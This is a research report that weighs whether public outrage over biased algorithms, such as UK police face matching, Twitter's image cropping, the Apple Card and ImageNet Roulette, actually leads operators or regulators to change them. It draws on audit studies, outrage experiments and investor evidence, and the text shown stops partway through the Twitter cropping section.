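# Does Public Outrage Over a Biased Algorithm Get It Changed? Mechanisms, Cases and Evidence

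## What counts as outrage, a biased algorithm and a change

A biased algorithm is an automated system whose outputs or errors systematically disadvantage a group of people. Automated systems screen job applicants, set credit limits, match faces for the police and decide how many hours of home care a disabled person gets. Their faults often come to light only after release, when the people affected compare their results. Some of these discoveries cause public outrage, meaning anger about a system that many people express openly, online or in the street. In 2019, customers accused the Apple Card of giving women lower credit limits than their husbands, and in 2020, Twitter users protested that the site's image-cropping tool seemed to favour white faces.

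Real change sometimes follows public outrage over a biased algorithm, up to the withdrawal of the system or a new law. Nobody knows how much of that change the outrage causes.

### Outrage

In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) sorted 1,060 reported incidents by what happened afterwards. They define one category, "public outcry", as concern, anger or dissatisfaction from members of the public, often through online or grassroots channels. It includes social media backlash, petitions, boycotts and protests. This report uses "outrage" a little more narrowly, to mean anger from many people.

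Much of the outrage consists of very short posts. In *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023) analysed nearly 18,000 tweets from four disputes and sorted them by what each tweet did. They use "amplification" for posts that spread the case by sharing articles or findings or by tagging people, and "escalation" for emotional reactions, which are usually brief and often full of swearing or jokes. Because people also speak of escalating a complaint to someone in authority, this report uses "emotional escalation" for these reactions and "official escalation" for cases where a regulator, legislator or court takes up the complaint.

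Outrage also differs from an organised demand. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 cases in which people made specific demands of whoever was responsible for a system, and excludes general online discussion. It would count a lawsuit that drew little attention, but not a week of angry tweets addressed to nobody. Its results apply to outrage only where outrage and organised demands overlap, as they often do.

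Xiao and colleagues and Pi and colleagues both used incident databases, public collections of reported AI harms compiled mostly from news coverage. A harm that angered nobody is less likely to make the news and therefore less likely to enter a database. Xiao and colleagues warn that their source may over-represent high-profile cases.

### Bias

Police forces across the UK search a national collection of about 19 million custody photographs with face-matching software made by Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured how that software performed for different groups, using pictures of 401 volunteers and a test database of about 180,000 images. One measure was the false positive identification rate, which is how often the software lists a candidate when the person searched for is not in the database. This rate depends on the threshold, the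 similarity score a face must pass to be listed.

At a threshold of 0.8, the rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. In 10,000 such searches for each group, that would produce about 4 false leads for white people, 400 for Asian people and 550 for Black people. Among Black people, the rate was much higher for women (9.9%) than for men (0.4%).

At a stricter threshold of 0.9, the software produced no false positives. But it missed more of the people who were in the database, and how often it missed them differed by race. It found 98% of Asian people, 91% of white people and 87% of Black people. The same product can therefore look fair or unfair depending on the threshold its user sets and which error one counts. The direct harm of a false match falls on the person whose old custody photograph comes up as a possible suspect, not on the unknown person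 in the police's picture.

The laboratory would call a system "equitable" if its performance does not vary between groups, if the variation is not statistically significant, or if the variation makes no practical difference to the people concerned. The third condition is open to interpretation, so an operator and its critics can accept every figure in the test and still disagree about whether the system is biased.

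*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) separates cases in which a single output is enough to show a problem from cases that require comparison. When a programmer found that Google Photos had labelled his Black friends "gorillas", nobody had to show that the app did this more often to Black people than to white people, because it should never have happened. When the researcher Latanya Sweeney searched for her own name and saw advertisements for arrest records, she had to search for many names and compare the results statistically to find out whether this was discrimination. An operator can do little except apologise for an output like the Google Photos label, but it can dispute the sample, method and claimed cause in a statistical comparison.

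### Who can change a system

The developer writes the software. The operator is the company or public body that runs the system and can change or stop it. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) uses "algorithm owner" in much the same sense. On a social media platform, one company is usually both developer and operator, so angry users know whom to complain to. Elsewhere, the two are often different organizations.

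The people running a system can reduce its bias, and bring it back, without the developer changing the code, as happened with the British police system. Cognitec wrote the software, the Home Office (the interior ministry) bought it, and individual forces run the searches. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the developer had a version 5.9 with a much newer algorithm than the version 5.5 that the laboratory tested. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, controlled the threshold. It learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, forces complained that they were losing leads, and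 the council reversed the order the following month.

Regulators and courts can compel a change, but only if they know about the problem. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, did not learn of the bias until late November 2025, more than a year after police chiefs did. It called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The US Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, citing, among other things, more false matches in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. A court can go further and strike down a system's use, as a state court did with an Arkansas algorithm that had cut people's home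 care.

Split responsibility also lets each party blame another. Job seekers sued Workday, which sells applicant-screening software, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday replied that employers made the hiring decisions and that anti-discrimination law did not apply to it. The court rejected this argument, but Pi and colleagues still list the case as unresolved, which they attribute to the harm being spread across thousands of applicants and many employers.

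### What counts as a change

The list below ranks the ways operators and authorities can respond to a complaint, from least to most substantial. It adapts the categories of Xiao and colleagues, who also supply most of the examples. The list is also the standard for judging every case in later sections.

1. A public statement. The operator apologises, explains itself or denies the fault, and the system runs on. Portrait AI, an app that redraws photographs as old European paintings, tended to turn people of colour white. Its description gained an apology and a promise to fix this "soon", but Li and colleagues found the problem still there when they wrote.
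2. An investigation. The operator, a journalist or a regulator examines the system. Nothing need come of it: New York's Rikers Island jail went on using an analytics system from the consultancy McKinsey after the news organisation ProPublica had published an exposé.
3. A repair, which changes the system while keeping it in use. LinkedIn reduced the gender bias of an algorithm that predicts names by drawing on more diverse name data.
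4. Removal of a feature. FaceApp, a photo-editing app, dropped a "hot" filter that critics said reinforced racist standards of beauty.
5. Abandonment, an operator's decision to stop developing or using a system because of its harms. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay, which had begun posting racist and misogynistic messages within a day of meeting Twitter's users.
6. A new rule. A law, regulation or binding policy reaches systems that nobody has complained about yet. In November 2026 the British government announced safeguards and an independent watchdog for police facial recognition in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).
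7. Redress, which means reversing past decisions or compensating the people harmed. British school-leavers got corrected grades after the government dropped its 2020 grading algorithm.

Redress comes last because all the other outcomes concern only what happens in the future. A company can repair or scrap a system without doing anything for the people the system has already harmed.

The ranking is rough, since a thorough repair may do more good than a weak rule. New York City's rule, for example, requires employers to disclose their use of AI in hiring and publish audit results, but not to act on what the audits find. The outcomes also need not follow the order of the ranking. Arkansas was still resisting an audit or withdrawal of its algorithm when it provided back pay to people whose care the algorithm had cut, according to Pi and colleagues. The chatbot company Character.AI instead restricted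 minors' access before any of the families suing it had a result.

Studies also define their categories differently, which makes their totals hard to compare. Xiao and colleagues put ending a single feature and ending a whole product in the same category. Johnson and colleagues count a decision not to build a proposed system as abandonment, so some of their cases never harmed anyone.

### The phases of a user-driven audit

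Outrage often starts with a user-driven audit, in which ordinary users work together to test a system for harmful behaviour and post what they find. Shen and colleagues collected 15 cases, studied four of them closely and proposed that these audits have four phases: initiation, awareness raising, hypothesising and testing, and remediation.

One of the four concerned Yelp, the business review site. Around 2011, small business owners in different places noticed that good reviews were vanishing from their pages after they had turned down offers to advertise with the company. This was the initiation, and it was typical because nobody had set out to audit anything. The owners raised awareness by posting on Yelp's own discussion forums, where they also formed and tested hypotheses. Some suspected Yelp was punishing them for not advertising, while others thought the filter hid reviews from people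 with few friends and no profile picture. Owners compared the reviews that Yelp hid with those it recommended, and reviewers posted new ones to see whether they would show up. For remediation, the owners turned to the courts. They and others filed close to 700 lawsuits over the years, and none succeeded, for lack of scientific evidence that the bias existed.

Another of the four cases went almost the opposite way. Guests on the hotel site Booking.com who gave the lowest mark on every question found that the site still calculated a score of 2.5 out of 10. They had no forum and could warn one another only in their reviews, so the case attracted little publicity. Yet the distortion was real and easy to show, and Booking.com later lowered the minimum score to 1. Shen and colleagues think this was probably an indirect result of the audit. Inflated hotel scores are not bias against a group of people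 in the sense used here, but the two cases suggest that the volume of a complaint is not a reliable measure of its effect.

In this scheme, "remediation" covers publicity, lawsuits, changes by the company and repairs that users carry out themselves. TikTok users, for instance, deliberately watched and commented on videos by LGBTQ+ people and people of colour that they believed the site's algorithm was suppressing. Publicity alone counts as no change on the list of outcomes above, so an audit can reach its fourth phase while the system stays the same.

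Real cases skip phases, stop early or start again. The Portrait AI complaints did not lead to a fix. Google announced in 2020 that it had dealt with gender stereotypes in its translation tool, but in 2021 users found the same fault in other languages and the process began again. When Li and colleagues plotted the tweets they had collected over time, they found theorising, evidence and anger mixed throughout. The four phases also cover little of what happens inside the organisation being criticised. A later model by Johnson and colleagues, based on 40 campaigns to get systems abandoned, adds phases for dialogue with the operator and for a decision before the system's "death".

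### What would have happened anyway

A change that follows outrage may already have been under way, so saying that outrage caused it is a claim about what the operator or regulator would have done otherwise. The British police system shows how the order of events can mislead. The Home Office published the evidence of bias on 4 December 2025, criticism from regulators and the press followed within days, and a new algorithm came in 2026. However, the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the tests, published with the evidence, already reported that the department had bought a replacement and had it independently tested. A companion Home Office *Summary* (2025) on that replacement adds that the department had chosen it through an open procurement. The later criticism therefore cannot have caused the purchase. It may still have affected how quickly the new software came into use, how strictly the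 police set it or what the government put into its rules of November 2026, but we can't tell from the published record. The bias had not gone by then, since police inspectors still found that the algorithm wrongly flagged people from ethnic minorities more often, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. It is even harder to tell why private companies change their algorithms. Johnson and colleagues, who worked from public documents, suspect that some organisations dropped their algorithms for reasons they never gave, such as pressure from shareholders or poor financial projections.

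## How a complaint about an algorithm becomes public outrage

In a series of experiments about hiring, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues found that people react less angrily to discrimination by an algorithm than to the same discrimination by a person (*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*). This makes it harder to raise anger about a biased algorithm than about a biased person.

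### Less anger at a machine

In most of the experiments, participants read about a fictional technology company, AeonTech, that hired almost none of the many women who applied for engineering jobs. This was because the first round of screening, which gave each applicant one to five stars, systematically gave women fewer. Some participants read that a human resources specialist had assigned the stars, and others that a self-learning algorithm had. In the central experiment, 770 Americans then rated their anger, outrage and disgust at the discrimination from 0 to 100. The average was 73 for the specialist and 61 for the algorithm, a gap of 0.42 standard deviations. Psychologists usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

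The first 240 participants did not show a statistically significant difference, so the researchers registered a plan to recruit more and ended with about 800. Adding participants after seeing the results makes a false positive more likely. But the finding held after a statistical correction, and five further experiments on race, age and sex discrimination showed the same pattern. In these samples, the effect ranged from 0.80 in the smallest (122 people) to 0.26 in the largest (1,503 people in the UK who roughly resembled the population). The effect is probably real but modest.

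Bigman and colleagues think people are less outraged by a biased algorithm than by a biased person because they see less prejudice in a machine. In the central experiment, participants rated whether the screener was sexist, disliked women or did not want to hire them. The average rating was 75 for the human specialist and 59 for the algorithm. Among participants who saw the same amount of prejudice, outrage did not differ significantly between the human and the algorithm.

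A correlation like this cannot show that the perceived motive causes the outrage, so the researchers also varied the motive. They told some of 783 participants that the algorithm came from a company run by men and known for its hostility to women, and others that it came from a company run by women that paid both sexes equally. Outrage averaged 5.83 out of 7 in the first group and 4.96 in the second. Outrage at a human recruiter averaged 5.85, almost the same as in the first group. Some of this may be anger at a sexist company. Another experiment gave the theory less support. Describing the algorithm as humanlike made participants see more prejudice in it (60 instead of 46 out of 100), but their outrage stayed at 52. Still, a critic who can point to prejudice among the people who built a system may get a stronger reaction than one who can point only to its outputs.

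Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, those who said they knew most about AI showed the biggest difference between their outrage at a human and at an algorithm. The same employees were no less likely to want a public apology, an internal audit or more women hired when an algorithm, rather than a human, was at fault. The sample was small, but the result suggests that people can be less angry and still want the same remedy.

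Anger at the operator matters more than anger at the software in determining whether outrage changes a system, and the evidence is mixed on whether using an algorithm reduces that anger. One experiment measured 458 participants' outrage at a company before and after they learned of the discrimination. Before, they were more outraged at a company that screened with an algorithm (24) than at one that used a person (11). Afterwards the figures were 65 and 60, not a significant difference. The discrimination added less outrage when an algorithm was responsible, but the company that used one still faced no less outrage overall. In a separate experiment, participants who compared two discriminating companies side by side judged the one with the algorithm a little less harshly (54 against 60).

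The gap was wider on legal liability. Bigman and colleagues told 225 men that rejected applicants were suing AeonTech for intentional discrimination and asked whether the company was liable. Agreement averaged 67 when a person had done the screening and 49 when an algorithm had, an effect size of 0.61. The researchers chose only men to get the views of the group that had not suffered the discrimination. They also asked specifically about intent, which is hard to find in software, so the result may not apply to claims that don't require proof of intent.

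All these participants read a short text that presented the discrimination as established, often by an external audit. Outside a laboratory, somebody has to discover it first. Most participants also had no personal stake. In the large British sample, the gap was clear among men but only borderline among women, whom the algorithm in the story had harmed.

### Knowing, seeing and comparing

Before people can be angry about a biased algorithm, they have to know it exists, see what it does and compare their results with other people's. This is much easier with some systems than with others.

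Twitter's image cropping was easy to test. In September 2020 a doctoral student, Colin Madland, noticed that the site's preview of a picture of himself and a Black colleague kept showing his own face, even when he swapped their positions. Other users then put Barack Obama and the white senator Mitch McConnell far apart in one tall image, so that the preview could show only one of them. The algorithm seemed to select McConnell in every arrangement. Anyone with an account could repeat the test in a minute with the same two photographs, and thousands of people could see the result. Twitter later dropped the automatic cropping.

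The Apple Card's algorithm was harder to test. People had to apply for the card, which could affect their credit rating, and then find someone in a similar financial position to compare credit limits with. Married couples could compare limits with each other, but a single woman with a low limit would have had little reason to suspect bias. The software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on 7 November 2019 that his limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Staff told him it was "just the algorithm". Others, including Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, then described similar experiences.

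Many people never get this far because, as Li and colleagues point out, those whom algorithms assess for housing, child welfare investigations or police attention often cannot test the system and may not know it exists. The public is therefore likely to be outraged more by faults that are easy to see than by those that do the most damage. Better tools can help people see what an algorithm is doing. Motahhare Eslami, who co-authored the study, had earlier helped build one that showed Facebook users which of their friends' posts the site's algorithm was hiding.

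### Who posts, and what they post

Li and colleagues give the most detailed account of what happens next. They found their 17,984 tweets by searching for keywords and filtering out irrelevant results. The tweets covered four disputes, over the image cropping, the Apple Card, Portrait AI (the app that tended to turn people of colour white) and ImageNet Roulette (an art project that labelled people's photographs, often offensively). The researchers sorted 1,800 tweets by hand and trained a classifier to sort the rest with 88% accuracy.

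They assigned each tweet at most one of five roles. Hypothesising tweets propose an explanation for the algorithm's behaviour or a way to test it. Evidence collection tweets present a result, such as a cropped picture or a credit limit. Contextualisation tweets relate the case to wider social or technical questions, and include tweets by sceptics who think the critics are jumping to conclusions. The other two roles are amplification and emotional escalation.

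| | Twitter cropping | ImageNet Roulette | Portrait AI | Apple Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 11,323 | 2,813 | 1,440 | 2,408 |
| People who posted | 10,160 | 2,286 | 1,226 | 1,687 |
| Share who posted more than once | 5.9% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| Tweets on the busiest day | 3,378 | 617 | 102 | 595 |
| Likes | 695,094 | 46,698 | 46,429 | 200,681 |
| Retweets | 10,926 | 3,807 | 1,503 | 8,537 |
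| Hypothesising | 5.7% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Evidence collection | 9.7% | 52.4% | 72.5% | 3.7% |
| Amplification | 4.7% | 30.6% | 17.6% | 85.1% |
| Contextualisation | 8.1% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 10.6% |
| Emotional escalation | 69.2% | 13.3% | 8.1% | 0.3% |

The mixture of tweets varies from case to case. Emotional escalation made up more than two thirds of the tweets about Twitter's cropping but almost none of those about the Apple Card, where most people shared news articles. The researchers could not fully explain the difference, but the Apple Card had heavy press coverage from the start, so there were plenty of articles to share. Users of ImageNet Roulette and Portrait AI had amusing or insulting pictures of themselves to post, which counted as evidence even if they weren't meant as complaints.

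In each of the four cases, between 86% and 94% of participants posted exactly once. Conversations in three of the cases averaged only 1.1 to 1.3 tweets, so most posts in the collected data got no reply. The exception was Twitter's cropping, where conversations averaged 13 tweets. Part of that difference may come from the method, since a different researcher collected the cropping tweets with slightly different software. Even so, the term "user-driven audit" implies more cooperation than the other three cases had, because people often didn't know that someone else had already posted the same discovery.

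A single tweet of this kind probably achieves nothing, but Li and colleagues argue that thousands of them can push a subject into Twitter's trending topics and attract journalists, who bring it to the attention of the operator or a regulator. They also cite earlier research in which emotionally charged tweets were more likely to be retweeted, so on this view an angry tweet about a badly cropped photograph is useful even if it adds no evidence.

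The accounts that post the most are usually not the ones that get the most attention. For each case, the researchers listed the ten accounts with the most tweets and the ten whose tweets drew the most likes and retweets. For ImageNet Roulette, Portrait AI and the Apple Card, only one account per case appeared on both lists. The ImageNet Roulette account belonged to Kate Crawford, one of the project's two creators, and the Apple Card account belonged to Hansson. The account that tweeted most about the Apple Card was a bot that combined headlines from conservative American news outlets.

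The ten accounts with the widest reach in each dispute had a median of about 422,000 followers for ImageNet Roulette, 123,000 for the Apple Card, 7,400 for Twitter's cropping and 4,700 for Portrait AI. The medians for the ten busiest accounts were far lower, at about 11,000, 2,700, 840 and 590 respectively. The gap is partly a matter of definition, since people with many followers collect many likes. Li and colleagues think influential accounts are probably essential to a successful audit. But the biggest of the four disputes, over Twitter's cropping, grew without the huge accounts that took part in the disputes over ImageNet Roulette and the Apple Card.

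### ImageNet Roulette

ImageNet is a database of 14 million labelled pictures that helped make modern image recognition possible. Researchers at Princeton and Stanford began publishing it in 2009. They took its categories from WordNet, a dictionary-like database from the 1980s, collected matching pictures from search engines and paid about 50,000 online workers to check them. The categories included 2,832 for people. Some of these were slurs, and others, such as "debtor", described things that a picture can't show.

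The artist Trevor Paglen and the researcher Kate Crawford trained a program on these pictures and put it online as ImageNet Roulette, where it labelled photographs that users uploaded. White users often got absurd labels, such as "pipe smoker" for an editor at a technology magazine, while people of colour reported racist slurs (Ruiz, 2019, *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images*). Unlike the other three cases, this was a demonstration by people who already knew what was wrong. They ran the program but did not control ImageNet itself, which belonged to the university researchers.

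The project went viral in September 2019. On 17 September the ImageNet team announced that it would remove about 600,000 pictures of people. Ten days later Paglen and Crawford took the program offline, saying it had achieved its aims. Li and colleagues attribute the removal to the project and the attention it generated, citing Ruiz's article.

The dates do not support this. The announcement was a research post by Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, and it gives the following chronology:

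- 1 September 2018: the clean-up project begins, with money from the US National Science Foundation.
- January 2019: the team disables downloads of the full database, leaving only a subset of 1,000 categories used in a well-known competition.
- August 2019: the team submits a paper on its methods for peer review.
- 17 September 2019: the team announces that it has found 1,593 offensive or potentially offensive categories and will remove them with their 600,040 pictures.

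The earliest tweet Li and colleagues found about ImageNet Roulette dates from March 2019, when it was still a physical exhibit. By their account, the project had begun half a year earlier. Tweets about it peaked on 18 September, the day after the announcement.

An operator has an interest in saying that it was already fixing the problem, so its word alone is weak evidence. But Paglen, the artist, confirmed part of the story in an interview with Barber (2019), in *The Viral App That Labels You Isn't Quite What You Think*, when he complained that much of the data had disappeared in January "without anybody saying anything". Ruiz's article also reports that the team had been working on the problem for a year. Only the team can vouch for the reason for the January removal. A graduate student who had asked for the data and got no answer told Barber that he had attributed its disappearance to technical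 trouble with an ageing website.

The outrage may still have affected when and how the team spoke. For eight months the team did not publicly explain why it had removed the data. It then published a detailed post about the removal five days after Paglen and Crawford's exhibition opened in Milan, while its paper was still under review. The post does not mention the exhibition, and it stresses that its five authors alone initiated and carried out the work. Relations with critics stayed awkward. When the team later published a method for blurring faces in the database, two other researchers, Abeba Birhane and Vinay Prabhu, urged it to cite the critical work whose ideas they saw in the paper, including ImageNet Roulette, according to VentureBeat's *ImageNet creators find blurring faces for privacy has a minimal impact on accuracy*.

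The repair went further than the announcement. In March 2021, ImageNet (2021) reported removing 2,702 categories of people from the full database, which would leave 130 of the original 2,832. Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, instead count 158 remaining, and found that problematic pictures and categories were still in the database.

More importantly, hardly anyone used the cleaned version. Luccioni and Crawford checked 65 image recognition models in a popular public library, 20 of which were made after the cleaned version came out. Only one was trained on it, while 24 of the 65 were trained on the 2011 version, which the official site no longer offered. Paglen had predicted something like this in 2019, pointing out that copies of the old data were still on servers and home computers everywhere. However, the offensive labels may never have done much harm in practice.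 The ImageNet team told Barber that most researchers use the competition subset, whose only categories for people are scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

### Portrait AI

The Portrait AI app, apparently made by a single developer, came out around February 2020, and people installed the Android version more than a million times. Users began tweeting about its bias around May 2020, but there was never a surge of tweets. The busiest day, in January 2021, had only 102. Li and colleagues found very few news articles and no celebrities or regulators taking an interest. When their study was published in 2023, the developer had added many other art styles but not the promised fix.

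Most users enjoyed the app and posted their portraits without mentioning bias. Some who noticed it were forgiving. One wrote that the developer was probably not at fault, since there are few classical portraits of people of colour and the program had learned from the portraits that existed. This fits Bigman and colleagues' explanation for weaker outrage, because the user saw a harm but no prejudiced person behind it.

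### How much amplification and anger matter

Li and colleagues conclude that amplification and emotional escalation seem "especially critical" for raising awareness and getting a response from operators and authorities. Their figures at first appear to support this. The two roles made up 26% of the tweets about Portrait AI, the only case without a substantial response, compared with 44% for ImageNet Roulette, 74% for Twitter's cropping and 85% for the Apple Card.

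Tweets about Portrait AI and ImageNet Roulette drew almost the same number of likes, 46,429 and 46,698, so popularity alone cannot explain why one operator acted and the other didn't. Posts about ImageNet Roulette spread faster and further, with six times as many tweets on the busiest day and two and a half times as many retweets. This suggests that a sudden burst of attention may work better than attention spread over a longer period.

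But the ImageNet clean-up was under way before the burst, so the different outcomes aren't evidence that the burst brought about change. The operators also faced different pressures and had different resources. University researchers depend on their standing among colleagues, and these researchers already had public money to study the fairness of their data. The other operator was a lone developer with a popular app, who had neither that pressure nor those resources. Likes are also a poor measure of outrage in both cases, since many must have gone to funny labels and attractive portraits.

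Only 0.33% of the tweets about the Apple Card, about eight, counted as emotional escalation, yet a regulator announced an investigation. The announcement came two days after Hansson's first complaint and two days before the busiest day on Twitter, so some of the amplification was probably people sharing articles about the investigation, which cannot have helped cause it. A few prominent complainants may have mattered more than the total number of tweets. Twitter had also responded to the complaints about its cropping by the busiest day of that dispute.

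People may have been angrier than the small number of emotional tweets suggests. Each tweet had at most one role, so a furious tweet that linked to an article could count as amplification, and the researchers analysed only the text, not the pictures. Hansson's own thread was clearly angry. A safer reading is that a case can get an official response without thousands of short emotional outbursts.

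The choice of cases is also a problem. Li and colleagues deliberately picked disputes with high visibility and many participants, because they needed enough tweets to analyse. They did not compare these with complaints that attracted few tweets, or with faults that operators fixed after a private email. The four cases also differ in the type of system, the operator and the kind of harm, so any pattern among them could be a coincidence. The researchers credit the tweets with changes in three of the four cases, but acknowledge that their descriptive figures cannot identify causes. Amplification remains a plausible way for people to learn of a fault they would not have noticed themselves, but the study does not establish that amplification or anger makes an operator change anything.

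### Finding complaints before they spread

Complaints can also reach the people in charge without outrage, if somebody looks for them. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) at Google and the University of Edinburgh used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. The model picked out 575,000 that seemed to describe harm from AI, summarised them and grouped them into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. The filter missed few relevant posts, but in a check of 100 posts, about three in ten of those it had flagged were not about AI harm.

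The largest of the 12 categories was general frustration, which applied to 45% of the posts. In the algorithmic bias category, the biggest group of posts came from gig workers, such as delivery drivers and paid data labellers, who complained about unequal and unpredictable pay. These workers have no access to the pay algorithm, but they can compare their earnings on forums. Another group of posts concerned hiring software, including automated video interviews that gave applicants little idea of how they were judged and made no allowance for disabilities. More than 70% of the posts described harm to the person writing, and faults that affected the writer less directly rarely appeared. Rowe and colleagues note that individuals often struggle to connect society-wide harms to a particular system.

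The method detects complaints quickly. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, a surge of posts from users who missed it appeared in the data within days. They were complaining about losing a product, not about bias, but the backlash led OpenAI to bring the model back before retiring it for good in February 2026. News-based incident databases would usually take longer to record such a surge, because a journalist has to write about it first.

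However, the system detects complaints, not outrage. It ignores posts of fewer than 50 words, which would exclude nearly all of the short, angry messages that Li and colleagues consider important. It also leaves out the comments under each post, where other users agree, object or add their own experience. Reddit's users are younger, more male, more American and better educated than the general population, so a bias that mainly harms older people or people who don't speak English could easily go unnoticed. The researchers also didn't test whether any company or regulator acted on what the system found.

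Changes to the platforms make outrage harder to study and perhaps harder to trust. Li and colleagues collected their tweets with a free tool, but Twitter, now called X, ended free research access to its data in 2023. Rowe and colleagues used a large existing copy of public Reddit pages, held by an organisation to which some of them belong. Outsiders cannot search that copy. They are due to get paraphrased summaries of the posts, which protect users' privacy but do not show how a complaint spread from one user to the next. In 2023, Li and colleagues only needed to check the most active accounts for bots, and they found one. Platforms now carry a growing number of posts written by AI, so an operator who receives thousands of angry messages has more reason to ask how many come from people.

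## How companies respond: repair, withdrawal, denial and delay

Once people are angry about a biased algorithm, the company that runs it has to decide whether changing it is worth the cost. Doing nothing may damage the company's reputation, drive away users or advertisers, upset staff and invite lawsuits or new regulation. Changing the system costs money, and the company may lose what the current system earns or saves. Outrage can increase the harm from doing nothing but does little to make a fix cheaper, so angry users should succeed most often where the fix is cheap.

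Pi and colleagues describe how Google yielded to one protest and resisted another. In 2018, more than 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and several resigned. Within months, Google said it would not renew the contract. From 2021, hundreds of workers protested against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. The contract bars the companies from stopping the service because of a boycott, and they have continued to provide it. Neither dispute was about a biased algorithm, and the second protest was smaller, but letting the Maven contract expire was clearly easier for Google than breaking the Nimbus contract.

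### Do investors care?

A fall in the share price would give managers a strong reason to act. In *The Ethics of Biased Artificial Intelligence*, an undergraduate thesis at the University of Pennsylvania, Chinchankar (2022) looked for such falls after three news stories. The stories were about an Amazon recruiting algorithm that marked down CVs with terms associated with women, the Apple Card dispute, and Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru, a researcher who had written about the dangers of language models.

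The method, called an event study, compares a share's actual return on a given day with the return one would expect from its usual relationship to the market:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β measures how strongly the share normally moves with the market, and α is its average return apart from market movements. Chinchankar estimated both from an earlier 255-day period, then averaged the abnormal returns of ten large US technology companies.

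| Event | Date used | Day before and event day together | Event day | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's recruiting algorithm | 10 October 2018 | +0.12% | −0.68%* | +1.83%* |
| Apple Card | 19 November 2019 | +0.70% | +0.30% | +0.05% |
| Google's dismissal of Gebru | 4 December 2020 | −1.46%* | −1.21%* | +1.23% |

\* Statistically significant at the 5% level or better.

Chinchankar concluded that the shares did not react consistently. They fell on two of the three days but rose by about as much or more the next day, and other news about the same companies came out at the same time.

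This is very weak evidence that investors don't care about bias. The figures are averages for all ten companies, so if Amazon's shares alone had fallen by 3%, a simple average would have shown a fall of only 0.3%. The date used for the Apple Card is ten days after a regulator announced an investigation, when investors already knew about the complaints. Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, was not among the ten companies. The Google story was about a dismissal rather than a biased product. The check on the method is also doubtful, because Chinchankar accepted an average gain of 8.4% across the ten companies as a sensible reaction to Bill Gates leaving Microsoft, and it is hard to believe that one man leaving one company caused so large a gain.

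Company filings offer better evidence. Companies listed in the US must tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) used language models to compare 1,901 reported AI incidents with what the companies involved told investors before and after. In 82 cases of discrimination, the company had not previously disclosed discrimination by AI as a risk. In only one of those cases did the company disclose that risk in its next filing.

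Companies have since become more open about such risks in general. Before 2024, their filings left out the relevant type of risk for 85% of incidents that demeaned or stereotyped a group, compared with 3% since then. But companies began listing many kinds of AI risk at around the same time, after the release of ChatGPT, which suggests a general change in what they disclose rather than a response to particular scandals.

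A company can also fix a system without telling its investors, and a single incident may be too small to matter to a company the size of Alphabet. Investors do seem to react to some incidents, since Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study by Jiang and colleagues in which share prices reacted less to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed the risk. A company that expects no reaction from investors may still care about its users, staff or reputation, and Twitter is the best-documented example.

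### Twitter's image cropping

In 2018, Twitter started using the algorithm that users later complained about, to make cropped pictures more consistent in size and fit more tweets on the screen. According to *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021), a model trained on records of where people look in pictures gave each point on a grid a "saliency" score, an estimate of how likely people were to look there. The software then cropped the picture around the point with the highest score. The model took only the picture as input and was given no information about anyone's race or sex.

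Senior Twitter staff replied publicly within days to Colin Madland's thread of 18 September 2020, in which the site's image preview kept showing his face rather than a Black colleague's. Blavity's *Twitter and Zoom slammed for racist algorithms* quotes two of them. Parag Agrawal wrote that Twitter had analysed the model before releasing it, but that it needed continuous improvement, and he praised the users' "public, open, and rigorous test". Dantley Davis, the chief design officer, first blamed the contrast with Madland's skin, which drew more criticism. He later wrote "It's 100% our fault" and promised to fix the problem.

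Twitter replied formally on 1 October in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020). It said that its tests had not shown racial or gender bias, but accepted that automatic cropping could do harm and that it should have published the tests. It promised to rely less on the algorithm and to let people preview how their pictures would appear.

The earlier tests were probably too small. Twitter had run 200 trials for each pair of groups, such as white and Black people, comparing one face from each group in every trial. If the model chose white faces 54% of the time, a test of that size would fail to find a statistically significant bias, by the usual standard, about four times in five. An operator can therefore truthfully say that it tested for bias and found none, even when bias exists.

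Yee and colleagues, who all worked at Twitter, then ran a much larger test. They used about 2,800 photographs of celebrities, divided into Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For each comparison, they put 10,000 random pairs side by side and recorded which photograph contained the highest-scoring point. A fair model, by their measure, would choose each group half the time. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) gives the differences from that:

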